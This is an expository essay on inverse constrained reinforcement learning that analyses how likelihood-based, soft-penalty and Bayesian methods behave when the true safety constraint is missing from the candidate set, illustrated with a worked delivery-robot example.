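# Learning constraints when the true constraint is missing from the candidate set

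## What it means for the true constraint to be missing

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the rules a person was obeying from recordings of their behaviour. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Rewards are a clumsy way to express prohibitions. A designer who rewards a kitchen robot for making toast can easily forget to mention the plates it must not break, because a human helper would understand that without being told, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. The alternative is to infer the prohibitions by watching a careful human helper. If the helper repeatedly passes up a quick, high-reward action, a rule presumably prohibited it.

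Every method of this kind picks its answer from a set of possible rules, called the candidate set. This set may be a short written list, all the cells of a map, or everything that a neural network of a certain design can express. The true constraint is the rule that the demonstrator obeys and that the agent should obey too. Theorists in this field usually assume that the candidate set contains the true constraint. Kim and colleagues state this assumption in half a sentence of their problem definition. But designers use these methods because they don't know the rule, so they can hardly guarantee that the candidate set contains it.

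### Decision processes, constraints and the nominal model

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and R(ξ) is its total reward.

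Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that may not appear in any trajectory. A constraint can forbid a state (entering a certain cell), an action (braking harder than a certain limit) or a feature (doing anything on a blue tile). Their example starts with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one road the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and one car's engine cannot accelerate it at more than 4 m/s². Both restrictions are treated the same way mathematically. The nominal model is the general model and its reward, without these two restrictions.

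A nominal model can also come from data. Scobee and Sastry fitted a reward to people walking across an empty floor, then placed an obstacle there and inferred its position from the detours of 16 volunteers. More often the researcher assumes the reward, because many different pairings of reward and constraint would produce the same behaviour and fixing the reward removes much of the ambiguity (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still fix the reward in the main setting of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

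A hard constraint gives every violating trajectory probability zero, whereas a soft constraint makes violations less likely by applying a finite penalty. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) define the demonstrator's reward under soft constraints as the nominal reward minus the penalty. (Liu and colleagues also use "soft" for a cap on expected total cost, which an agent may exceed on some runs if it stays well below it on others.) A soft constraint with a large enough penalty is almost equivalent to a hard one. In Glazier and colleagues' grid worlds, a straight move subtracts 4 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 10 and a violation subtracts 50. Under the exponential model described below, a penalty of 50 divides a trajectory's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

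With smaller penalties, the difference appears when the agent moves to a new task. Liu and colleagues give an example along these lines. The shortest path runs through a particular state and earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. Either a prohibition on the state or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this. In a similar task where the detour earns only 8, an agent that learned the prohibition still takes the detour, but one that learned the penalty takes the shortest path because it earns 8.5 even after the penalty.

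### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

People are not perfect optimisers, so the methods need a model of someone who mostly, though not always, does the profitable thing. The usual choice is the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought into the field in 2008. In an environment where actions have certain outcomes, it gives each feasible trajectory the probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z.

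Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all feasible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 every feasible trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward and drop it from the notation, so one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely.

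A hard constraint C works by striking trajectories out. The violating ones get probability zero, and the sum Z shrinks to Z(C), which runs over the permitted trajectories only. The permitted ones keep their odds relative to one another. Let m(C) be the nominal mass of C, meaning the probability, under the nominal model, of the trajectories that C would forbid. Then Z(C) = (1 − m(C))Z, and every permitted trajectory has probability

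P_C(ξ) = P(ξ) / (1 − m(C)).

The formula is exact only for deterministic environments. When actions have random outcomes, researchers either treat it as an approximation or switch to a "causal" version of the model, as Glazier and colleagues do. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exponential form for demonstrators who share constraints but have different rewards.

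### Why there has to be a list

The second formula has the awkward consequence that forbidding any undemonstrated trajectory raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose a candidate constraint would forbid trajectories with a total nominal mass of 0.2, and no demonstration contains any of them. Imposing it multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the likelihood of 20 demonstrations rises by a factor of about 87. The increase is the same whether the trajectories were dangerous or merely unpopular. So if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, the best fit is to forbid every pair that nobody demonstrated, as Scobee and Sastry point out.

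Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that, instead of enumerating trajectories, train a policy and then look for a constraint that separates it from the expert. If the training encourages randomness, as it commonly does, the policy will occasionally visit every reachable state, and the constraint that best separates the two forbids every state the expert missed. Shah and colleagues saw a mild form of this on a grid of 36 tiles. They gave their method 20 demonstrations, half from a walker that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rock, and treated every unvisited tile as a candidate. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither walker had visited, even though it had a threshold for rejecting constraints that improve the fit only slightly.

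Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to restrict the learner, such as drawing up a library of plausible constraints from domain knowledge or penalizing larger constraint sets. They choose to consider only constraints on single states, single actions and single features, which their algorithm adds one at a time until the improvement becomes small. Restricting the candidates also makes the search manageable. Their 9-by-9 grid with eight moves has up to 648 state-action pairs, and so up to 2⁶⁴⁸ possible constraint sets, a number with 196 digits. For rules about whole sequences of events, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) describes the space of possibilities as often infinite.

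The true constraint can still be missing when a neural network replaces the list of candidates. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues (2020) trained a network to score how permissible each state-action pair is, and they also had to add a term that discourages forbidding too much. The network can express a vast number of rules, but they all judge one state-action pair at a time, using only the inputs the network receives. It cannot express a rule that depends on anything else.

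Guarantees about the true constraint can depend on its being in the candidate set. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy trained under their learned constraint earns at least the expert's reward and breaks the true constraint barely more than the expert does, with the excess shrinking as training continues. Their proof compares the learner's choices of constraint with the best choice in the candidate set, so it supports a conclusion about the true constraint only if the set contains it. Work on imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's policy, makes a similar assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the expert's policy lies in the learner's class and drops that assumption, but still assumes that the true reward lies in the reward class.

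### Three ways of being absent

Sometimes no candidate refers to the feature that the rule is about. The clearest published cases come from reward learning, the related problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues' *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person pushes on a robot arm to keep cups close to the table, but distance to the table is not on the robot's list of things people might care about. In another of their examples, the person wants fragile objects handled gently and the robot has no representation of fragility. Tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the robot assigns probabilities only to the hypotheses it has. The same problem can occur in constraint learning. For example, candidates that refer only to position cannot express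 a rule about wet floors. If the candidates are single map cells, the learner can partly compensate by marking the cells that happened to be wet, but those cells will stay marked after the floor dries, and cells that get wet later will not be marked.

In other cases, the candidates concern the right quantity but have the wrong shape. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) built unsafe regions out of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. One test region was a U, which takes three boxes. After two demonstrations the method was still using two boxes, which fit the evidence but covered some safe ground. The third demonstration made a third box necessary, and adding it removed the error. A diagonal bar was harder because no finite number of these boxes reproduces it exactly; the method needed three boxes after one demonstration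 and six after four. Grid resolution causes similar errors. Chou and colleagues report that an older grid-based method misjudged part of the unsafe region because the grid cells did not line up with the region's edge. More data helped with the U because the method could enlarge its own candidate set, which is not possible with a fixed list.

The true rule may also have a logical form that no candidate shares. A typical candidate applies to each state-action pair separately, so it cannot express "sign in before entering the ward" or a limit of ten minutes in the ward per trip. It also cannot express a condition that the state does not record. Liu and colleagues mention the distance a driver should keep when merging onto a highway, which is shorter in slow, dense traffic and longer in bad weather. If the model does not record the weather, no fixed distance is the true rule. Scobee and Sastry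 left history-dependent constraints to future work. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, had already begun to infer specifications that are true or false of a whole trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, made the calculation efficient enough for longer trajectories.

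*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) goes further by searching over formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formulas are built from thresholds on single coordinates of the state, such as "the distance to the nearest red region exceeds 0.2". A genetic algorithm evolves the formulas, favouring those that every demonstration satisfies and that previously trained policies break. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy under the best-scoring formula, and the two steps alternate. In one navigation task, the true rule was to always avoid red and to avoid blue until reaching green. ILCL found a formula close to this rule from 20 demonstrations, and trajectories that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule 1.3% of the time.

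The comparison with other methods matters more here because it comes fairly close to an experiment with the true constraint deliberately removed. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features on which the true rules depended, so the constraint learners that score individual state-action pairs had the right features but not the right form of constraint. In new environments, every rival method, including two that learn rewards instead of constraints, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except one of the reward learners on a wiping task. The comparison isn't clean, because the rivals also differ from ILCL in how they train, a single bad time step counts as a violated run, and ILCL's own violation rate reached 63.3% on a task of inserting a peg into a tilted hole.

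Temporal logic also cannot express every constraint. Each building block in ILCL uses a single coordinate, so a slanted boundary can only be approximated by a staircase, and a running total such as energy used cannot be constrained unless a coordinate already records it. Whether a form or a feature is missing also depends partly on what the state records. An order rule becomes an ordinary state constraint once the state includes which steps the agent has completed, and Cho and colleagues add this information when they train their policies.

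### What only looks like absence

A true constraint may be in the candidate set but have no visible effect on behaviour. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, the demonstrators travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints forbade the diagonal move up and to the left. This constraint was among the candidates, but the algorithm never selected it, even with 100 demonstrations. Hardly anyone heading right would have made the move even if it were allowed, so its nominal mass was close to zero. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the constraints that remained possible after four demonstrations. The demonstrations alone left 256, and inferring that any lower-cost trajectory must have been unsafe reduced these to 3. They warn that the demonstrator's cost function can make it impossible ever to narrow them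 to one.

New tasks that make the forbidden behaviour attractive can reveal a constraint that earlier tasks did not, but they cannot add a missing constraint to a fixed candidate set.

Behaviour can also leave open which of two descriptions is the true constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver steering between trees. One description of the unsafe set is the trees themselves, and another is the larger set of positions and speeds from which a collision is inevitable. They prove that an expert avoiding the first behaves exactly like an expert avoiding the second, so the two cannot be told apart from safe demonstrations. For that driver and car, a list that contains either description therefore contains the true constraint. In a car with better brakes, some states in the larger set would be safe, so the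 two descriptions would no longer be interchangeable.

The last problem that can be mistaken for a missing constraint is a wrong model of the demonstrator. Suppose walkers avoid a corridor because it is cold, while the nominal reward counts only distance. The demonstrations won't fit the model even if every rule the walkers obey is in the candidate set. A wrong β has a similar effect, since it makes ordinary carelessness look like a departure from what the constraints predict. In these cases the reward or β needs correcting, and adding candidate constraints would only hide the error.

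### A delivery robot

The running example is an invented delivery robot that can cross a building by five routes. The true rule is "never cross the wet floor".

| Route | Nominal probability | Share among rule-abiding demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, then loading bay | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wet floor only | 0.20 | 0 |
| Carpet | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Narrow aisle | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Perimeter | 0.15 | 0.3 |

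The nominal probabilities follow the maximum-entropy model. For example, the route through the loading bay is twice as likely as the perimeter route, so its reward is higher by ln 2 (about 0.69). The true rule removes nominal mass 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and dividing the three surviving probabilities by the remaining 0.50 gives the last column. With unlimited demonstrations, the observed shares match that column exactly.

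Given those shares, a learner free to forbid any set of routes would forbid only the two that cross the wet floor. With only five demonstrations, it would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of never seeing the narrow aisle, and would then forbid that as well. In a building with thousands of routes, most of the permitted ones would go undemonstrated. The designer therefore supplies a list of candidate constraints, none of which involves water.

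| Candidate | Routes it would forbid | Nominal mass |
|---|---|---|
| No loading bay | Wet floor, then loading bay | 0.30 |
| No central zone | Both wet-floor routes and the carpet | 0.70 |
| No narrow aisle | Narrow aisle | 0.15 |

A robot can reach the loading bay only by crossing the wet floor, so "no loading bay" forbids nothing that the true rule permits. However, it leaves the other route across the wet floor open. This fault is called under-inclusion, and any truly forbidden behaviour that the selected constraints allow is a missed hazard. "No central zone" covers the whole hazard but also forbids the harmless carpet, which is over-inclusion. "No narrow aisle" is unrelated to the hazard. A selected constraint that forbids something permitted is called spurious, so either of these last two would be spurious if a method selected it. Combining candidates does not solve the problem, because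 none of the eight possible combinations, including the empty one, forbids exactly the two routes across the wet floor.

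## What maximum-likelihood selection converges to

No combination of the delivery robot's candidates matches the true rule, so any method that picks from them will get something wrong. The kind of error depends on how the method scores candidates. Scobee and Sastry use likelihood, the probability that the observed demonstrations would have occurred with the constraint in force. Given enough demonstrations from people who never break the rule, the method errs only by forbidding too little. It keeps the candidates that lie entirely inside the hazard and drops the rest, so any part of the hazard that the remaining candidates don't cover is still allowed.

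*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses it but replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory is permitted with a neural network whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1.

### Scoring one candidate

Take N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, and call the whole set D. Under a constraint C that permits all of them, their joint probability is

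P_C(D) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N.

If C forbids even one demonstration, the joint probability of the demonstrations is zero. Otherwise, the numerator depends only on the demonstrations and the reward, so it is the same for every candidate, and a candidate can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C). Since Z(C) = (1 − m(C))Z, the candidate with the highest likelihood is the one with the largest nominal mass m(C) among those that no demonstration violates. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidates as equally probable in advance, so this candidate is also the most probable given the demonstrations.

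The demonstrations affect this choice only by ruling out the candidates they violate, and the nominal model alone determines how the remaining candidates rank. Compared with imposing no constraint, an unviolated candidate C raises the log-likelihood by exactly −N log(1 − m(C)), whichever permitted routes the demonstrators took. (All logarithms here are natural.)

Calculating m(C) requires the probability that a trajectory touches the forbidden state, action or feature at least once. The standard maximum-entropy algorithm computes something close to this, the average number of times each feature occurs. It works backwards from the time limit to find the nominal policy, then forwards from the start to find these averages. But the averages count a path three times if it crosses three blue tiles, while m(C) should count it only once, because a ban on blue tiles removes the whole path however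 many it crosses.

Scobee and Sastry therefore changed the forward pass. For every state and time step, their version stores the probability of being there and how much of that probability comes from trajectories that have already touched the feature. Suppose the nominal model puts a walker in a certain blue cell at step 4 with probability 0.30, of which 0.10 comes from paths that crossed blue earlier. The algorithm adds only the other 0.20 to the mass of "no blue tiles". It also treats each state and action as a feature, so one pass gives the mass of every candidate and puts forbidden cells, moves and colours on the same scale. In their grid world, the algorithm selected a feature constraint first, then an action constraint, then a state constraint.

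*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments where actions have random outcomes. For each candidate, the extended method computes a ratio F that takes the place of 1 − m(C). Imposing the candidate divides the probability of every demonstration from a given starting state by F. The method rejects candidates that exclude a demonstration and selects the one with the lowest F from the rest, which is the same selection rule as in the deterministic case.

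### Adding candidates one at a time

A single candidate often explains only part of the behaviour, so the algorithm builds a combination of candidates that forbids every trajectory any of them forbids. At each step, it recalculates the model under the constraints selected so far and adds the unviolated candidate with the most remaining nominal mass. Remaining nominal mass is the probability, under the updated model, of the trajectories the candidate would newly forbid.

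This greedy procedure can miss the best combination of a given size. Suppose four routes never appear in the demonstrations. Routes 1 and 2 each have nominal probability 0.20, and routes 3 and 4 each have 0.15. Candidate K forbids routes 1 and 2, candidate L forbids 1 and 3, and candidate M forbids 2 and 4. The algorithm picks K first, which covers 0.40, and adding either L or M raises the total to 0.55. The best pair is L and M, which covers 0.70.

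Finding the best combination is an instance of the maximum-coverage problem, in which one must pick a fixed number of sets that together cover as much weight as possible. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. But Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, proved that the greedy choice always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best choice covers. Scobee and Sastry carry the proof over to constraints. After i steps, their algorithm has covered at least

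1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the largest nominal mass that any i candidates could cover without forbidding a demonstration. This comes to 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it falls towards 63% after that. In the example with four routes, the algorithm achieved 0.55/0.70, or 79%.

The guarantee compares the greedy combination with the best one available from the same candidate set, so it holds even when the candidates are unrelated to the real rule. It also matters only if the algorithm stops early. In the example, a third step adds the last candidate and closes the gap. More generally, combining all the unviolated candidates forbids no demonstration and covers the most nominal mass possible, so an algorithm that never stopped would select every one of them that forbids anything new.

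The stopping rule therefore does much of the work. Scobee and Sastry don't base it on the likelihood, because the probability of a set of demonstrations depends on how many there are. They use the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost per demonstration by predicting with the wrong distribution, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For a demonstrator with distribution q and a model P_C, it is

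KL(q ‖ P_C) = Σ q(ξ) log(q(ξ) / P_C(ξ)).

The algorithm uses the observed shares of the demonstrations in place of q. Adding an unviolated candidate with remaining nominal mass p multiplies the predicted probability of every demonstration by 1/(1 − p), so the divergence falls by exactly −log(1 − p). The algorithm stops when no candidate would reduce the divergence by more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 for their main results because it kept false positives low while still fitting the behaviour well. A fall of 0.1 corresponds to p = 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095, so the rule accepts any unviolated candidate that accounts for more than about 9.5% of the behaviour currently predicted, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

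Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive a closely related score for rules about whole trajectories. The score is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the teacher's probability of satisfying the rule and one with the probability under random actions. If the teacher always satisfies the rule, the score reduces to −log(1 − p), where p is now the probability that random actions break the rule.

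Because the threshold applies to the remaining mass, a candidate can pass by removing less of the original mass as constraints accumulate. Once the selected constraints have removed half of the original nominal mass, a candidate needs to remove only 4.8% of the original to pass. The rule can also reject a true constraint that the candidates can express. Suppose the hazard has nominal mass 0.50, and ten candidates each forbid a separate tenth of it. Together they make up the true constraint, but each one alone lowers the divergence by −log(0.95), or 0.051. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm stops before selecting any of them, while with a threshold of 0.05 it selects all ten.

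In Scobee and Sastry's experiment with people walking around an obstacle, the algorithm similarly marked only some of the obstacle's cells. After that, its model predicted so few walkers in the remaining cells that adding them would have improved the fit very little. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold would pick up the missing cells, at the risk of more spurious selections.

### Maximum likelihood with a wrong model

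When none of the available models is correct, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, which statisticians call the pseudo-true model. In constraint learning, this is the best-fitting candidate, or the best-fitting permitted combination. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, examined whether this limit exists and is meaningful, and credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first studying the question in the 1960s.

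*MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of Stanford lecture notes, derives the result. As the data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a model f approaches its expected value under the true distribution q. This equals the expected value of log q minus KL(q ‖ f). The first term is the same for every model, so the model with the highest likelihood is eventually the one with the lowest divergence. The theorem assumes that a single model has the lowest divergence and that the distributions meet some technical conditions. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes convergence to the pseudo-true model under such conditions as desirable, since someone who knows nothing about the true model still gets the closest available approximation to it.

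How desirable this is depends on whether the designer needs closeness in KL divergence. A model can predict a demonstrator's behaviour well on average and still permit an action the demonstrator never takes.

Hard constraints don't meet the usual technical conditions because they assign some trajectories probability zero, which has no finite logarithm. If the list of candidates is finite, the same conclusion still follows from a direct argument.

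### The limit for hard constraints

Suppose a candidate constraint forbids something that the demonstrators do with probability ε > 0, however small. Its model gives those trajectories probability zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. A single demonstration of the forbidden behavior eliminates the candidate, so the probability that it remains after N demonstrations is (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

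Now take a candidate that forbids nothing the demonstrators ever do. Substituting P_C(ξ) = exp(R(ξ))/Z(C) into the divergence gives

KL(q ‖ P_C) = log Z(C) + (terms that do not contain C).

So the candidate affects the divergence only through log Z(C), and the smallest Z(C) wins. This holds even if the nominal reward is wrong, although a wrong reward will assign the wrong nominal masses. With a correct reward, the demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model under the true constraint, written C*, and the other terms add up to −log Z(C*). The divergence is then

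KL(q ‖ P_C) = log(Z(C)/Z(C*)) = log((1 − m(C)) / (1 − m(C*))).

If the reward is correct, unlimited data also eliminates every candidate that forbids a permitted trajectory. The maximum-entropy model gives every permitted trajectory some probability, so the demonstrators eventually take all of them, even the unattractive ones, and violate any candidate that forbids one.

In the limit, the selected constraints forbid nothing that is permitted, so any remaining error is under-inclusion. The divergence can fall to zero if some combination of candidates matches the true constraint exactly and selection doesn't stop early at the threshold. Otherwise, the residual divergence is −log(1 − h), where h is the share of the learned model's predicted trajectories that cross the missed hazard.

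*Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) studies the same kind of mistake in hidden Markov models, which are used to infer an unseen sequence of states from noisy observations. It proves a bound on how far the inferred probabilities can shift when an analyst imposes the wrong hard constraints.

Scobee and Sastry divided their floor into a grid of one-foot-square cells and made each cell a candidate constraint. A thin diagonal barrier on such a floor could cut through many cells without filling any of them. Each of those cells would contain some safe ground, so with enough demonstrations someone would step on the safe part of each one and eliminate it as a candidate. In the limit, the method would learn no constraint from the barrier, even though nobody ever crossed it.

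The convergence is also abrupt. Demonstrations only eliminate candidates, so with a finite list, the algorithm's answer stops changing once every candidate that the demonstrators will ever violate is gone. Most statistical estimates instead keep fluctuating around their limit, by less and less as the data grow. If each demonstration has probability ε of violating a candidate, that candidate is eliminated after 1/ε demonstrations on average, so one that overlaps only slightly with permitted behaviour may outlast any realistic dataset.

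All of this depends on the demonstrators eventually doing everything the rule permits. If a demonstrator were a perfect optimiser who always took the single best permitted route, the demonstrations would never rule out a candidate that bans the other permitted routes. This is one way innocent candidates get selected.

### A stand-in for the wet floor

For the delivery robot, "no central zone" has the largest nominal mass, at 0.70, so the algorithm selects it first until a demonstration rules it out. This constraint forbids the carpet, which rule-abiding demonstrators take 40% of the time. The probability that it remains a candidate after N demonstrations is therefore 0.6^N, which is 0.078 for five and 0.006 for ten. On average, it takes 2.5 demonstrations to eliminate it.

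"No loading bay" has a smaller mass, 0.30, but nobody who obeys the true rule can violate it. The table gives the probability of each result with Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1.

| Selected constraints | Wet floor closed? | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loading bay | No | 75.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| No loading bay and no narrow aisle | No | 16.6% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
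| No central zone, with or without no narrow aisle | Yes | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

The residual is log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats, before the robot has learned any constraints. Selecting "no loading bay" reduces it to log(0.7/0.5), or 0.336 nats, and more data will not reduce it further. The improvement of 0.357 nats is more than three times the threshold, so this is a strong discovery by the algorithm's criterion. But under the learned model, two in seven deliveries still cross the wet floor by the other route.

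The candidate "no loading bay" fits the demonstrations only because, in this building, avoiding the wet floor means avoiding the bay, which is itself safe. An engineer who read the output could easily conclude that the bay was dangerous and the floor was not. If someone opened a dry corridor to the bay, the learned constraint would forbid harmless deliveries. The guarantee against over-inclusion therefore covers only the environment in which the demonstrators worked.

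Qadri and colleagues' work on drivers contains a more benign stand-in. They prove that a single exact round of a related method, starting with no constraint and using a fully flexible classifier, recovers the larger of their two unsafe sets, the states from which a crash is inevitable. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm includes a discrete counterpart of this step. After forbidding a state, it also forbids every action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until nothing changes. Unlike "no loading bay", the larger unsafe set covers the whole hazard, but it too depends on the circumstances of the demonstrations, in this case the demonstrator's car.

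The table also shows that more data can make the agent less safe. With no demonstrations, the algorithm would always select "no central zone", and the robot would never cross the wet floor. One demonstration lowers the chance of selecting this constraint to 60%, and ten lower it to 0.6%. The demonstrations are all genuine, and any that rule out "no central zone" do so correctly, because it forbids something harmless. But it was also the only candidate that covered the whole hazard.

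The early protection was accidental, because the method tends to forbid whatever is missing from the demonstrations, and it also ruled out the carpet, the most popular permitted route. With a better candidate list, extra data would not remove the protection, so this loss is not a reason to collect fewer demonstrations. If the designer added a candidate that forbade only the second route across the wet floor, the algorithm would keep it together with "no loading bay", and the pair would match the true rule exactly. Extra data does harm when every candidate that covers the hazard also covers some permitted ground, because the data will eliminate those candidates and leave the hazard uncovered.

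### What a single violation does

We have assumed so far that the demonstrators never break the rule. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that it may otherwise learn a less restrictive set. They left relaxing this requirement to future work.

Suppose that in 1% of deliveries a hurried demonstrator crosses the wet floor to the loading bay. "No loading bay" then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 demonstrations and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. By then, ordinary deliveries will almost certainly have eliminated the other two candidates, so the algorithm returns no constraints. This leaves the nominal model, which predicts that half of all deliveries cross the wet floor, when demonstrators cross it in only 1%.

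Adding the true rule, "never cross the wet floor", to the candidate list would not help, because the same slip would eliminate it. Collecting more data would not help either, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain a slip. At one slip per thousand deliveries, a constraint has a 37% chance of remaining after 1,000 demonstrations and almost no chance after 10,000.

McPherson and colleagues soften the constraints without escaping this problem. Their version can cap the probability of entering a dangerous state at each step, instead of forbidding the state outright. But a lower cap always fits better as long as it permits every demonstrated step, so the best-fitting cap is set by the riskiest step in the whole dataset. If one demonstrator once took an action with a 90% chance of ending up in the dangerous state, the fitted cap is at least 90%. (In their experiment they fixed the cap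 at 25% instead of fitting it.)

Statisticians recognise this as a general weakness of KL divergence. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, call the closest model in KL divergence highly non-robust, because a tiny change in the true distribution can make a completely different model the closest. In one of their examples, the data are flips of a coin that rarely or never lands heads, and the candidate models are a coin that never lands heads and a fair coin. If heads is impossible, the first model fits perfectly and its divergence is zero. If heads has any positive probability, even one in a billion, the first model's divergence is infinite and the fair coin becomes the best fit. This closely matches the delivery robot example, where heads corresponds to crossing the wet floor, the coin that never lands heads to the true rule, and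 the fair coin to the nominal model, under which the robot crosses exactly half the time.

The same example shows that the estimate from a finite sample can differ from the best-fitting model. If heads come up on average much less than once in n flips, most samples of size n contain none, and maximum likelihood picks the coin that never lands heads, although with enough data it would converge to the fair coin. A designer might therefore learn a sensible constraint from a few hundred demonstrations, only for maximum likelihood to reject it once the dataset is large enough to include the first slip.

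Robust statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown point, the share of corrupted data an estimator can withstand before its answer becomes arbitrary. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025) puts it at essentially zero for KL-based fitting of models with hidden structure, such as mixtures of several populations. In maximum-likelihood constraint selection, one corrupted demonstration is enough to remove a candidate, however many others support it.

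Park and colleagues suggest choosing the closest model by a measure less sensitive to occasional mistakes, such as the Hellinger distance or the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Knoblauch and Vomfell (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance*, prove that corrupting a fraction ε of the data changes this distance by at most a fixed multiple of ε, whatever the corrupted data are. For the delivery robot with a 1% slip rate, the total variation distance from the demonstrators' behaviour is 0.29 for the model with "no loading bay", 0.41 for the one with "no central zone" and 0.49 for the one with no constraints. A method that minimised this distance would therefore keep "no loading bay" despite the slips, but the second route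 across the wet floor would stay open, because changing the measure doesn't add the missing constraint to the candidate set.

It also has drawbacks. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) finds that measures less sensitive to rare observations give less precise estimates when the model is correct. Total variation is also harder to estimate from demonstrations. Knoblauch and Vomfell's guarantee requires a number of observations roughly proportional to the number of distinct outcomes, which is manageable for five routes but not for the trajectories of a realistic robot. Ranking candidates by likelihood requires no such estimate, only checking for violations and computing Z(C) for each candidate.

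## What soft penalties and Bayesian methods converge to

People sometimes break rules they generally follow, and a single careless delivery can eliminate a hard constraint from consideration. Some violations are accidents, and others are deliberate. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Soft-constraint methods allow for both kinds of violation by attaching a finite penalty to each candidate. Bayesian methods can use the same penalties, and they also keep a probability for every candidate instead of choosing one.

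When the true constraint is missing, a hard method eventually discards a candidate that forbids some permitted behaviour, but a method with a finite penalty can keep that candidate at reduced strength, however many demonstrations there are. The agent then avoids some harmless behaviour and still does some of what the true constraint forbids. Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for every candidate, don't fix this, because with enough data the probability concentrates on whichever available hypothesis fits best.

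### Fitting a penalty

Glazier and colleagues' method, MESC-IRL (Max Entropy Inverse Soft Constraint IRL), describes each move by a list of features. On their 9-by-9 grids, the list has 92 entries: 81 for cells, 8 for directions of movement and 3 for colours. Each feature has a known nominal weight, and the weights add up to the nominal reward. The method learns a penalty for each feature and subtracts it from the nominal weight.

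To fit the penalties, the algorithm compares how often the current model predicts each feature with how often that feature occurs in the demonstrations. The predicted frequency minus the observed frequency is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the algorithm raises the penalty on features the model predicts too often and lowers it on those it predicts too rarely. The fit is complete when the frequencies match, so the fitted model reproduces whatever violation rate the demonstrators had.

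Glazier and colleagues describe their goal as finding a minimal set of constraints, but their gradient contains no term for the number of penalties. A feature that appears slightly less often than the model predicts therefore gets a small positive penalty, and no term in the gradient reduces that penalty to zero.

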